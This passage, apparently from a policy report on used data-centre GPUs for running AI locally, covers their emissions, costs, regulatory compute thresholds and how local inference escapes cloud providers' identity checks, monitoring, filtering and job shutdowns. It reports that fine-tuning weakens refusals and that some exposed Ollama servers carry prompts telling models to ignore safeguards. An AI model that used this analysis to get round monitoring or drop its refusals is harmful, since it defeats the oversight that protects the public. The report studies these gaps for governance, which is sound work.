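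The clean grid helps the T4 because manufacturing it emitted only 10.3 kg, compared with 26.6 kg for the newer card, and that difference makes up more of the total when electricity causes few emissions. In Québec, embodied carbon was up to 20% of the T4's footprint and 31% of the newer card's, compared with 1% and 2% in a western US region that relies on coal and gas.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a T4 in Québec emits less than an RTX 6000 Ada in California, even with a batch of 64. This is mostly because of the location, since the newer card would emit less than the T4 at that batch size if both were in Québec. They measured only the GPUs, but the T4 took 2.2 times as long with the 7-billion-parameter model, so the rest of the computer would have to stay on longer. If the T4 drew its full 70 watts and the rest of the computer another 60, the computer with the T4 would use about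 13% more energy in total than the one with the newer card.

Shi and colleagues used old cards alongside a new one rather than in its place. In one arrangement, an A100 processes the prompt and a T4 or V100 generates the answer. In another, the old card runs a small draft model and the A100 checks its output. Their system picks the arrangement with the lowest emissions that still answers at least 90% of requests on time. It reduced emissions by up to 40.6% compared with an A100 working alone, mostly when requests were infrequent.

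Not all of that saving came from the old cards. At higher request rates, the system often ran both the draft model and the main model on the A100 alone, while the A100 in the comparison did not use drafting. The grid had the opposite effect from the one in the T4 study. Savings were smaller in northern Sweden, at up to 27.9%, than in California or the American Midwest, because the paired cards saved energy but added embodied carbon, so they helped more where electricity was dirtier.

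Cao and colleagues tested the conditions that suit old cards least. They kept the GPUs fully busy, used a B200 as the main comparison and spread a large model over 16 V100s. A person choosing between an old and a new card for private use will have a workload closer to the T4 study's single requests. But someone choosing between an old card and a hosted service has to compare the card with a data center that serves many users at once. By the V100 study's figures, eight B200s running the 70-billion-parameter model on decode-heavy work use about 0.06 kWh per million tokens. The home V100 uses about 30 times as much with a model less than half the size.

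### If more people buy the cards

Cao and colleagues' costs for old GPUs rely on second-hand prices that are low because few people want the cards. They point out that if many organizations followed their example, the added demand would push prices up and could remove the savings.

How much V100 prices would have to rise to erase the cards' cost advantage depends on the work. With the small model on prefill-heavy work, V100s drawing 150 watts would stay cheaper than an H100 at Chinese electricity prices until they cost about $880 each. With the large model on decode-heavy work, even V100s drawing the study's 60 watts would lose their advantage at about $190 each, slightly less than the team paid for its cards in 2024.

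## What cloud-based oversight can and cannot see

A lawyer who runs a model on his own V100s keeps client files away from outside companies, but those companies also cannot tell if someone misuses the model. A cloud provider can check who its customers are, monitor and refuse requests, close accounts, report large training runs and stop jobs. On a used card, only the owner could do these things, and an owner who works alone has little reason to.

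How much a provider can observe depends on what it sells. A company that hosts a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, receives every prompt and generates every answer. A company that only rents out GPUs knows who pays and how many GPUs the customer uses, but it doesn't normally read what the customer's programs process. Moving an open-weight model from a rented GPU to a used card therefore removes only the rental company's records, because no model host was receiving the prompts before the move.

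*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) traces the recent idea of using those records for oversight to two proposals. In 2023, Egan and Heim argued that the US government should require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify theirs. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies should also secure AI systems, keep records, verify that customers follow the rules and help enforce them. Both proposals mainly concerned training, which involves a few large customers running long jobs. Ansari points out that running models involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated, so the same checks would have to work differently.

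### Customer identity

Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services and found that all four link requests to an account. This is less thorough than a bank's identity check, although Anthropic's privacy policy allows for collecting identity documents or biometric data in some cases.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train very large models. It had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI. Soon afterwards, Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that many rules made under the order would stay in place until agencies withdrew them. But this rule was only a proposal, so cloud companies continued to set their own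 policies on identity checks. The EU's AI Act doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers either.

The sale of a used V100 leaves an ordinary sales record, but the seller doesn't know which model the buyer will run, or whether they will use the card for AI at all. The model download is a better opportunity for a check. Hugging Face lets developers require users to log in, accept terms and share contact details before downloading a model. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, a license can count as open source even if the developer verifies users, provided the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. However, many developers release their models without any of these requirements, and anyone who has the file can copy it to other machines.

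### Monitoring and refusals

A model provider can search requests for signs of misuse, use a separate filter to block answers the model would otherwise give, and limit how many requests each customer sends. Providers' records of these requests are incomplete. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but lets some customers exclude their content or have no data retained.

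Ansari also assessed how well each check would work against 12 kinds of opponent: developers, operators, users and fine-tuners, each at three levels of capability. Output filtering was adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. The owner of a used card therefore lacks this useful but far from complete protection.

Developers train many models to refuse certain requests, and a copy running on a local V100 still has that training. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that fine-tuning can weaken such safeguards.

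Gomes also writes that programs such as Ollama separate inference from the monitoring that cloud services provide. A hobbyist at home is the only operator, but shared local systems can still be monitored. A university cluster's administrator can keep logs, set limits and close accounts, and a clinic with a shared server can do the same. Unlike large providers, these operators usually know their users, but they probably have less time and training to look for misuse.

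### Account bans and stopping a job

A provider that finds misuse can close the customer's account, but the person can try another provider or open a new account under a different name. Ansari lists users who spread their requests over many accounts as one of the threats providers face.

Stopping a running job is a stronger measure. Of the three providers Ansari examined most closely, two offer a way to suspend or revoke a running deployment. A company that rents out GPUs can also cut off a customer who is training a model, even if it doesn't know what the model is for.

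No outside company can do either to a used card. A developer who discovers a serious flaw can withdraw the model from its official download page and publish a corrected version, but existing copies will keep working. The license may still forbid certain uses. The European Commission lets open-source licenses include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, has no list of forbidden uses. A developer could sue someone who breaks the terms, but would first have to learn of the violation.

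Ordinary law still applies to models run locally. Fraud is a crime wherever the model runs, and the police can seize a computer. A law office has the same duty of confidentiality whichever machine it uses. Gomes adds that companies that deploy modified models can be liable for harm under the EU's revised product liability rules. The main loss is speed, since a provider can block a request before it causes harm, while a court usually acts afterwards and only if someone complains.

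### Who has to report a large training run

Most current rules on large training runs apply to the developer, whoever owns the machines. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training. A developer training on its own used cards would still have this duty, but there would be no cloud company that might notice if it failed to report.

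The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

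In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered data centers capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, over 6,000 times the peak of a 128-V100 cluster. Ansari's comparison from September 2026 lists the order as revoked, with no federal successor. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

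South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, also imposes safety duties on models at 10²⁶ FLOP. Britain's approach is still voluntary, according to Ansari. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Those rules would therefore not cover a company running a model privately, on old cards or any other hardware.

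### Where used cards fall against the thresholds

The next table shows how long V100s would take to reach each threshold running nonstop at 30% of their 125 TFLOPS peak speed. At that rate, eight cards perform about 10²² FLOP a year and 128 cards about 1.5×10²³. For comparison, the table includes the two lowest thresholds for new models in a proposed treaty, which no country has adopted.

| Threshold for a new model | FLOP | 8 V100s | 128 V100s |
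|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty, monitoring | 10²² | About 1 year | 24 days |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 11 years | 8 months |
| Proposed treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | 106 years | 6.6 years |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1,060 years | 66 years |
| California, New York, South Korea | 10²⁶ | 10,600 years | 660 years |

The EU's threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations is the only one now in use that a cluster of V100s could plausibly reach. The Commission uses it as a guide, treating a model above it as general-purpose if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video, but makes exceptions for models that do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source developer is exempt from most of the documentation but not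 from the other two duties.

University groups are unlikely to meet even this threshold by accident. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation because it considered its examples of models below 10²³ unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. Academic groups and research nonprofits had trained those examples only for research. The Act also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before being placed on the market.

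A company has less reason to assume that a private cluster is exempt. The Commission counts a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others. A company that trains nothing can also become responsible for a general-purpose model if it builds the model into a product it offers in the EU and the original developer has clearly excluded the EU. A small firm that sells such a product should therefore read the model's license before considering its own computing power.

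Fine-tuning has a separate threshold. Under the Commission's guide, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B with about 7.2×10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 2.4×10²³ FLOP. The 10-million-token fine-tuning job described earlier takes about 1/500,000 of that threshold. Eight V100s would need about 25 years to reach it, and 128 would need 19 months.

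Even a national project can stay well below this threshold. The adaptation of Gemma 3 12B to Slovene, described earlier, took roughly 5×10²² FLOP if its A100s ran at 30% of peak. Since Google trained the original model on 12 trillion tokens, the project used about a sixth of the compute that would have made its developers providers.

If someone can neither find nor estimate the original training compute, the Commission uses a third of 10²³ floating-point operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A 128-V100 cluster would reach the lower figure in about 80 days. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet its criterion and that the criterion is mainly meant for the future.

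Gomes criticizes this approach because the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. The Commission would presumably reply that a simple number spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork. Both points are reasonable, but the modification rule can't serve as a general check on what people fine-tune at home.

The higher EU threshold, 10²⁵, may also change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted it updated because tens of models would soon pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising it would make no practical difference to owners of V100s, who are already far below it.

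### How the strictest proposal counts old chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the treaty in the table, which the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and accept that the treaty does not yet have political support. It is useful here because it limits hardware as well as training runs, and the hardware limit is almost exactly the size of the 128-V100 cluster.

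Under the proposal, any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a registered facility where inspectors could monitor it. A cluster exceeds the limit if it has more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. The rule has no exception for old chips. It covers AI chips made with a 28-nanometer process or anything more advanced, so it includes the V100, which TSMC made with a 12-nanometer process.

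The speed measure multiplies a chip's peak rate by the number of bits in each input. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,824. A V100 performs 125 trillion, which gives 2,000, about an eighth as much. The 128 V100s therefore count as 16.2 H100s and are just over the limit.

The V100 cluster exceeds the memory limit by much more. It has 2,048 GB, the equivalent of 25.6 H100s, while sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB. Scher and colleagues include memory to make it harder to spread a prohibited training run over many small groups of chips. This greatly affects old cards because they have a lot of memory for their speed. A P40 has almost a third of an H100's memory but only about a fortieth of its speed by this measure.

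Chips count together if they are in one place or in separate machines joined by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. The V100 cluster uses 100-gigabit connections. Cao and colleagues mention two such 128-card groups in a figure caption, and together these would count as about 32 H100s, measured by speed.

The registration rule would not apply to smaller machines. The lawyer's 12-card server has 30% of the memory limit, and the eight-card server that would suit most university groups has 10%. The rule would cover a research cluster or a small hosting company, but not the hobbyists and offices that use most of the machines described in this report.

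Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that much hardware. They estimated the price at about $500,000, while the V100 cluster cost about $22,000 in March 2026. Used cards therefore weaken the argument that price alone keeps private owners below the limit. Such a cluster still needs too much space and power for an ordinary home or office.

Counting V100s in H100-equivalents also makes them seem more useful for training than they are. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days; the V100s would take 24 days. The H100 estimate assumes 50% of peak performance instead of 30%, and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed but which the V100's tensor cores do not support.

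The proposal would also affect the supply of used cards. Owners would have to treat surplus and even broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and could not resell their parts without permission. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, or about eight V100s by speed. Owners of larger clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data center, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

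Finding small clusters would be slow. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 100 H100-equivalents by about day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. They do not expect governments ever to register single H100s. They concede that governments cannot stop people from using model weights already released. They would limit further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, about 200,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning job above.

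Better training methods would steadily weaken a fixed hardware limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If the limit had to fall at the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to one, roughly an eight-V100 server, in about two and a half years. They propose restricting AI research partly to avoid such reductions, because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

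### The case for overseeing inference

Training thresholds made sense while larger training runs were the main way to improve AI. In 2025, Caputo argued that companies were gaining more from other methods, especially having models reason at length before answering. He recommended that regulators also monitor data, algorithmic improvements and the computing used for inference. He wanted the burden to stay on large companies rather than users.

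*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier paper by Ansari, warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, because the patterns of computation that monitoring tools currently use to distinguish them may become more alike. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example of what training thresholds miss. A capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons longer or generates many answers.

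This argument applies only partly to used cards. An owner can let a model reason indefinitely, but a V100 runs it slowly. A 27-billion-parameter model writing 30 tokens per second continuously for a year performs about 5×10¹⁹ FLOP, half a percent of the lowest threshold in the table. A rule that counted inference computing would therefore exempt almost every home user, just as training thresholds do. Such a rule would be reasonable if the concern were very large numbers of AI agents, but of little use if one harmful answer were enough to cause damage.

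Inspecting individual requests would address that second worry, but Ansari notes that it reveals far more about people than monitoring a training run does, and that the law on such inspection is less developed than the technology. Many people bought their own cards to avoid this kind of monitoring.

### What is feasible outside the cloud

Ansari rates 15 of 20 possible checks on inference as deployable, meaning at least one major provider already uses the basic technology commercially. The ratings cover only commercial providers. Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage, where checks that depend on a platform are much less effective.

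Several authors would build the checks into the chip instead. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency to oversee both training and running AI, with hardware that reports its computing use directly to the agency. Gomes favors chips that can prove what software they are running, along with wide access to open-weight models. One such chip design, FlexHEG, could in principle show that a chip had not performed certain operations, but is still at an early stage.

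None of this helps much with the cards now on the used market. Such proofs need a protected computing mode that Nvidia offers on the H100 and B200 but not on the V100 or P40, which lack circuits that software can't add. Scher and colleagues consider tracking through firmware updates, but note that owners could decline to install them. Nvidia would also have to write the updates for cards whose driver support ends in 2028.

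Future used cards may be different. Companies already trade second-hand H100s, and hobbyists will probably be able to afford them eventually. The H100's protected mode lets an owner prove to someone else what the card is running, which could help a clinic that has to satisfy an auditor. The mode does not report anything by itself, and an owner who doesn't want oversight can leave it off.

Gomes therefore doubts that restricting open-weight models would make their use safer. People who lose legal access may turn to foreign providers, informal channels or their own machines, which regulators can observe less. Gomes expects subsidized access to monitored cloud services to keep more of this activity where auditors can check it. That might work for universities that mainly lack computing power. It would do less for people who buy used cards for privacy, since many of them could already use the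 same models for less money through a hosted service.

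## How much used cards add to the spread of local AI

If data centers shredded every GPU they retired, most people who run models on used cards could still run similar models some other way. The buyers with the fewest alternatives need a lot of GPU memory, have only a few thousand dollars and can't send their data to an outside company. Nobody has counted them, but they are probably a small share of the people who use local AI.

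### What buyers would use instead

Small models don't need a server card. At five bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes less than 9 GB, so it fits on a 12 GB gaming card.

Ordinary gaming computers can also run somewhat larger mixture-of-experts models, because these remain usably fast with part of the model in main memory. A blog post, *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, describes running Qwen3.6 35B at 35 to 40 tokens per second with 12.5 GB of its 26.6 GB on the GPU. The dense 27B model reached only about 4.5 tokens per second, which the blogger calls "borderline unusable". A 32 GB V100 would run the dense model about seven times as fast, as would a used RTX 3090 or a new 32 GB Intel card, which cost at most a few hundred dollars more.

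The savings from used cards grow with the amount of memory. *Silicon Showdown* (2026), a comparison of Nvidia gaming cards and Apple computers, describes home users as having to trade off the memory that large models need against the computing power that makes them fast. A set of V100s offers a fair amount of both, but it is noisy and takes work. The twelve cards in the lawyer's $9,450 server have as much memory as three DGX Sparks, which cost more than twice as much. With $10,000 and no used cards, he could have bought one Spark and run a smaller model, or put one gaming card in a server with several hundred gigabytes of main memory.

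New gaming cards may already be cheap enough for a company with heavy use. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested three Nvidia gaming cards and found that, at 30 million tokens a day, they paid for themselves within one to four months compared with commercial services. That is about 350 tokens per second around the clock, so the result applies to a busy office rather than one person.

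Anyone who can send data elsewhere has even cheaper options. Some hosted services are free up to a usage limit, and paid ones cost less than a used card for people who generate text for less than about four hours a day. A rented GPU suits an occasional large job, such as a week of fine-tuning.

A used data-center card decides whether someone can run AI locally when they need roughly 32 to 400 GB of GPU memory, have a small budget and must keep the work on their own premises. A law office with long case files can meet all three conditions, as can a university group in a country with few GPUs for rent. Without these cards, most hobbyists would have to accept a smaller model, slower answers or a higher bill. Their demand would also push up the price of used gaming cards, and some would give up.

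### How far behind the frontier these models are

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on one top gaming GPU match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes no newer estimate for gaming cards. One example in the underlying data is Qwen3 30B-A3B, which was released in late July 2025 and scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024 and o3-mini had scored 55 in January 2025, so the small model was six to eight months behind.

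Epoch's example was the 32 GB RTX 5090, which it said cost under $2,500. The small models in the comparison have at most about 33 billion parameters, which take less than 17 GB at four bits. A 32 GB V100 can hold all of them and a P40 can hold most, so owners of these used cards are no further behind than 5090 owners, though their models run more slowly. The 5090 has since become much more expensive, so used cards now matter more to people who want 32 GB on one card.

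Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) instead compared answers to real questions and found that local models did at least as well as frontier models 71.3% of the time in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. The questions were single requests for chat or reasoning, which are easier for a small model than hours of work as an agent.

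Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Few owners of used cards can run models like these. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at four bits each. It would need at least eighteen 32 GB V100s, six more than the lawyer owns.

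An owner who adds enough used cards to run the largest models shortens the lag by at most roughly three to nine months compared with someone who has a single card. That is the difference between Epoch's estimate for gaming cards and its estimate two months later, in October 2025, that the best open-weight models lag by about three months on average.

Small models are catching up with much larger ones. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That may have been too cautious, since Artificial Analysis already gives Qwen3.8 27B a score of 52 and the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 a score of 51, although the smaller model probably knows less about obscure subjects. It also writes a great deal of reasoning before it answers, which takes time on an old card.

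### How much computing power is involved

Summit, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shut down in November 2024, is a useful yardstick for the supply of V100s. NVIDIA's *Introducing the World's Most Powerful Supercomputer* and WikiChip, a reference site on processors, both list 27,648 V100s in Summit. At 125 TFLOPS each, they had a combined peak of 3.456 million TFLOPS, about the same as 3,500 H100s. The cards would have been enough for 216 clusters like the one Cao and colleagues built.

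It is unclear whether anyone resold the GPUs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2024) describes shredding and recycling more than 32,000 hard drives from the storage system because the data belonged to its users, but covers only the drives. For the laboratory's previous machine, Titan, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2020) reports that a recycler shredded the processors and GPUs for their precious metals and sold only the memory for reuse. A manager at Cray, Titan's manufacturer, explained that the GPUs' custom packaging made them hard to resell and that removing them would take too much labor.

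Sierra, a V100 machine built alongside Summit, ended the same way, in its case because it ran classified nuclear simulations. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* reports that staff had its boards and processors industrially shredded. Some supercomputers do reach the used market. Cheyenne, with 8,064 Intel processors, sold at auction for $480,085, according to Tom's Hardware. Summit is a good measure of size, but it is not a known source of hobbyists' cards.

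New shipments are far larger than what Summit could have supplied. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, reports that Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for five chipmakers. That puts the total at about 4.5 million, or 49,000 a day. At that rate, it took the industry less than two hours to ship as much computing power as all of Summit had. The shipment figures count 8-bit operations, which the V100's tensor cores can't do. On that basis, Summit equals half as many H100s, or less than an hour of shipments.

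Even if hobbyists, universities and small companies owned a million V100s, which is a very generous guess, the cards would equal only about 126,000 H100s. Chipmakers shipped that much computing power in under three days. It is also less than 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated for the whole world. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 2026.

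The next generation of used cards will be more powerful. Cao and colleagues expect millions of GPUs to enter the used market with each product cycle. A million used H100s would equal almost 7% of the January 2026 total, but the total will have grown by the time owners retire that many.

### What researchers have observed

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes the largest survey of local AI in use. The security company SentinelOne and the scanning firm Censys searched the internet for computers running Ollama that anyone online could reach. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can change this with one setting. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 publicly reachable computers running Ollama in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

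The scan detected 36% of these computers only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. It did not identify the GPUs, but it did record the models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the computers, and smaller models were nearly as common. Of all the quantized formats, 72% used four bits. Models like these fit on a gaming card, so few of the owners would have needed a used P40 or V100 to run them.

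The locations also show that "local" software often runs in the cloud. When the researchers grouped the computers by type of network, the largest cloud companies accounted for 32% and telecom and home networks for another 32%. Cloud-based oversight can therefore still reach a good part of this activity. But the scan can't show how many people run local AI, because it missed every copy of Ollama with its normal settings and everyone who uses llama.cpp or another program.

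At least 201 computers, about one in 870, had standard prompts with instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. The researchers could see only some of the prompts, so the true number may be higher. Using such a prompt is different from retraining a model to refuse less, and neither proves that the owner did anything harmful.

Download counts say even less about hardware, since a downloaded model could be running on a V100, a laptop or a rented GPU. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and Gomes notes that users increasingly publish modified versions of existing ones. Some of these have weaker safeguards than the originals. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file every day and people may share copies privately.

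Most recorded misuse of AI has involved hosted services. SentinelLABS notes that the leading providers have reported criminals and state-sponsored groups using their platforms for spam, phishing and disinformation. Providers have no records of what people do on home computers, so the lack of known cases involving used cards is weak evidence that there are none.

The exposed Ollama servers also make it harder to trace misuse to its hardware. A criminal can send requests to a stranger's open server for free, so the machine that ran the model may belong to a victim. Nearly half of the servers also listed their models as able to call outside tools, which makes an intrusion more dangerous for the owner.

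Researchers' tests give some idea of what attackers could do with open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Epoch doesn't identify the hardware in its summary. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, takes about 377 GB at four bits, so twelve 32 GB V100s would have just enough memory for a model of that size. At $1,000 per attack, a criminal would have little reason to build such a machine.

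People who break the law to get computing power also seem to prefer new chips. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That $160 million would have bought more than 2.6 million V100s at $60 each.

### Arguments about wider access

Privacy and research are two arguments for wider access, as the law office and the university clusters illustrate. A third is independence from a few large providers. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its technology chief describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster uses a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Gomes adds that only 39 countries have public cloud regions and only 30 of those have regions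 with GPUs. For people elsewhere, renting a GPU means sending data abroad.

This independence has limits. The same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, topped SentinelLABS's rankings by every measure, so owners around the world depend on what a few laboratories decide to release. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the llama.cpp project, finds that hardware companies contribute code partly to steer users toward their own chips, and concludes that local AI "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling". Some of the best examples of independence don't involve server cards. Mozilla's report also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone.

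The main argument against wider access is that it removes a point of control. SentinelLABS could not identify the network type of 16% to 19% of the servers it found, and even when investigators can identify a home network, they often have no legal way to shut down the model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. A cybersecurity capability that worries a cloud provider today may therefore be available without any provider within a similar period.

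Supporters of wider access can reply that releasing the weights removes most of that control, whatever card people use afterwards. This is a strong reply about used cards, because gaming cards run most of the same models. It is weaker for the largest models, because cheap memory lets more people run them privately, and one additional person can matter if the possible harm is great enough.

Cheaper computing may also help the largest companies most. When the price of computing halves, a hobbyist can afford a second card, while a company with a hundred thousand GPUs can afford a hundred thousand more and has the staff to use them to build a better model. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If these companies develop each new AI ability first, governments and security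 teams have some months to prepare before small users get it.

This argument applies only partly to used cards. A $60 V100 is of little use to a company that is short of space and electricity, so the fall in its price mainly benefits small buyers. But the first owner also gains from the sale. At the asking price and before the reseller's share, the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 listed would pay for about a hundred new servers with eight B200s each. A ban on resale would cost large companies a little money, while small buyers would lose a much larger share of their computing power.

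### Which policies could reach these cards

Governments have several ways to respond, and they differ most in whether they affect hardware and models that people already have.

| Policy | Cards already sold | Cards retired later | Models already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale records | Only when a dealer resells them | Yes | No |
| Destruction on retirement | No | Yes | No |
| Location features in new chips | No | Only chips that have them | No |
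| Safeguards at model release | Yes, for new models | Yes, for new models | No |
| Action against misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Resale records would cost little, since dealers already keep invoices. The records could help find someone who buys 128 cards at once, but would reveal almost nothing about a person who buys one V100. Private sales would be hard to cover.

Requiring destruction would cut off the supply of used cards, as shredding Titan and Sierra did for theirs. It would also make existing used cards more expensive and push buyers toward new hardware, which would add manufacturing emissions. Universities and small offices would be hurt most. A determined criminal could still buy a gaming card, rent a GPU or use somebody else's open server. Destruction makes sense for machines that hold secrets, but using it to limit AI misuse would seriously burden many lawful users while reducing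 misuse only slightly.

Gomes lists location checks built into chips as a defense against smuggling. Such a check could show that a chip had left the country named in its export license. It would not show which model the chip was running, and nobody can add it to a V100. Microsoft was still retiring V100 machines in 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, so a chip with a location check sold in 2027 might not reach hobbyists in quantity until the 2030s.

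Release is the last point at which one decision affects every copy of a model. A developer can test the model for dangerous abilities, release it in stages or keep the weights private. These steps limit what any hardware can run, including cards sold long ago. Built-in refusals are less dependable. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that current protections against tampering are insufficient. Withholding the weights is much more effective, but it also denies the model to every lawful user.

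Banning open-weight releases also works poorly if only one country does it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so an American ban would have left the stronger model available for download.

Only action against misuse itself covers cards and models already in private hands. This includes ordinary law enforcement, which usually comes after the harm. Gomes warns that liability mainly influences companies and does little about people who misuse a model and have no business to protect. Technical defenses can help earlier. Browser makers can deliver security fixes sooner after publishing them, which would protect users from the kind of attack Epoch tested, whether the attacker used a V100 or a rented H100. Owners of exposed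 Ollama servers can require a password, and internet providers could warn those who haven't.

None of these measures would stop a capable government. Ansari found no check on running models, even among those available to cloud providers, that was adequate against a state operating its own models. But a state can buy current chips, so it has little need for retired data-center cards.
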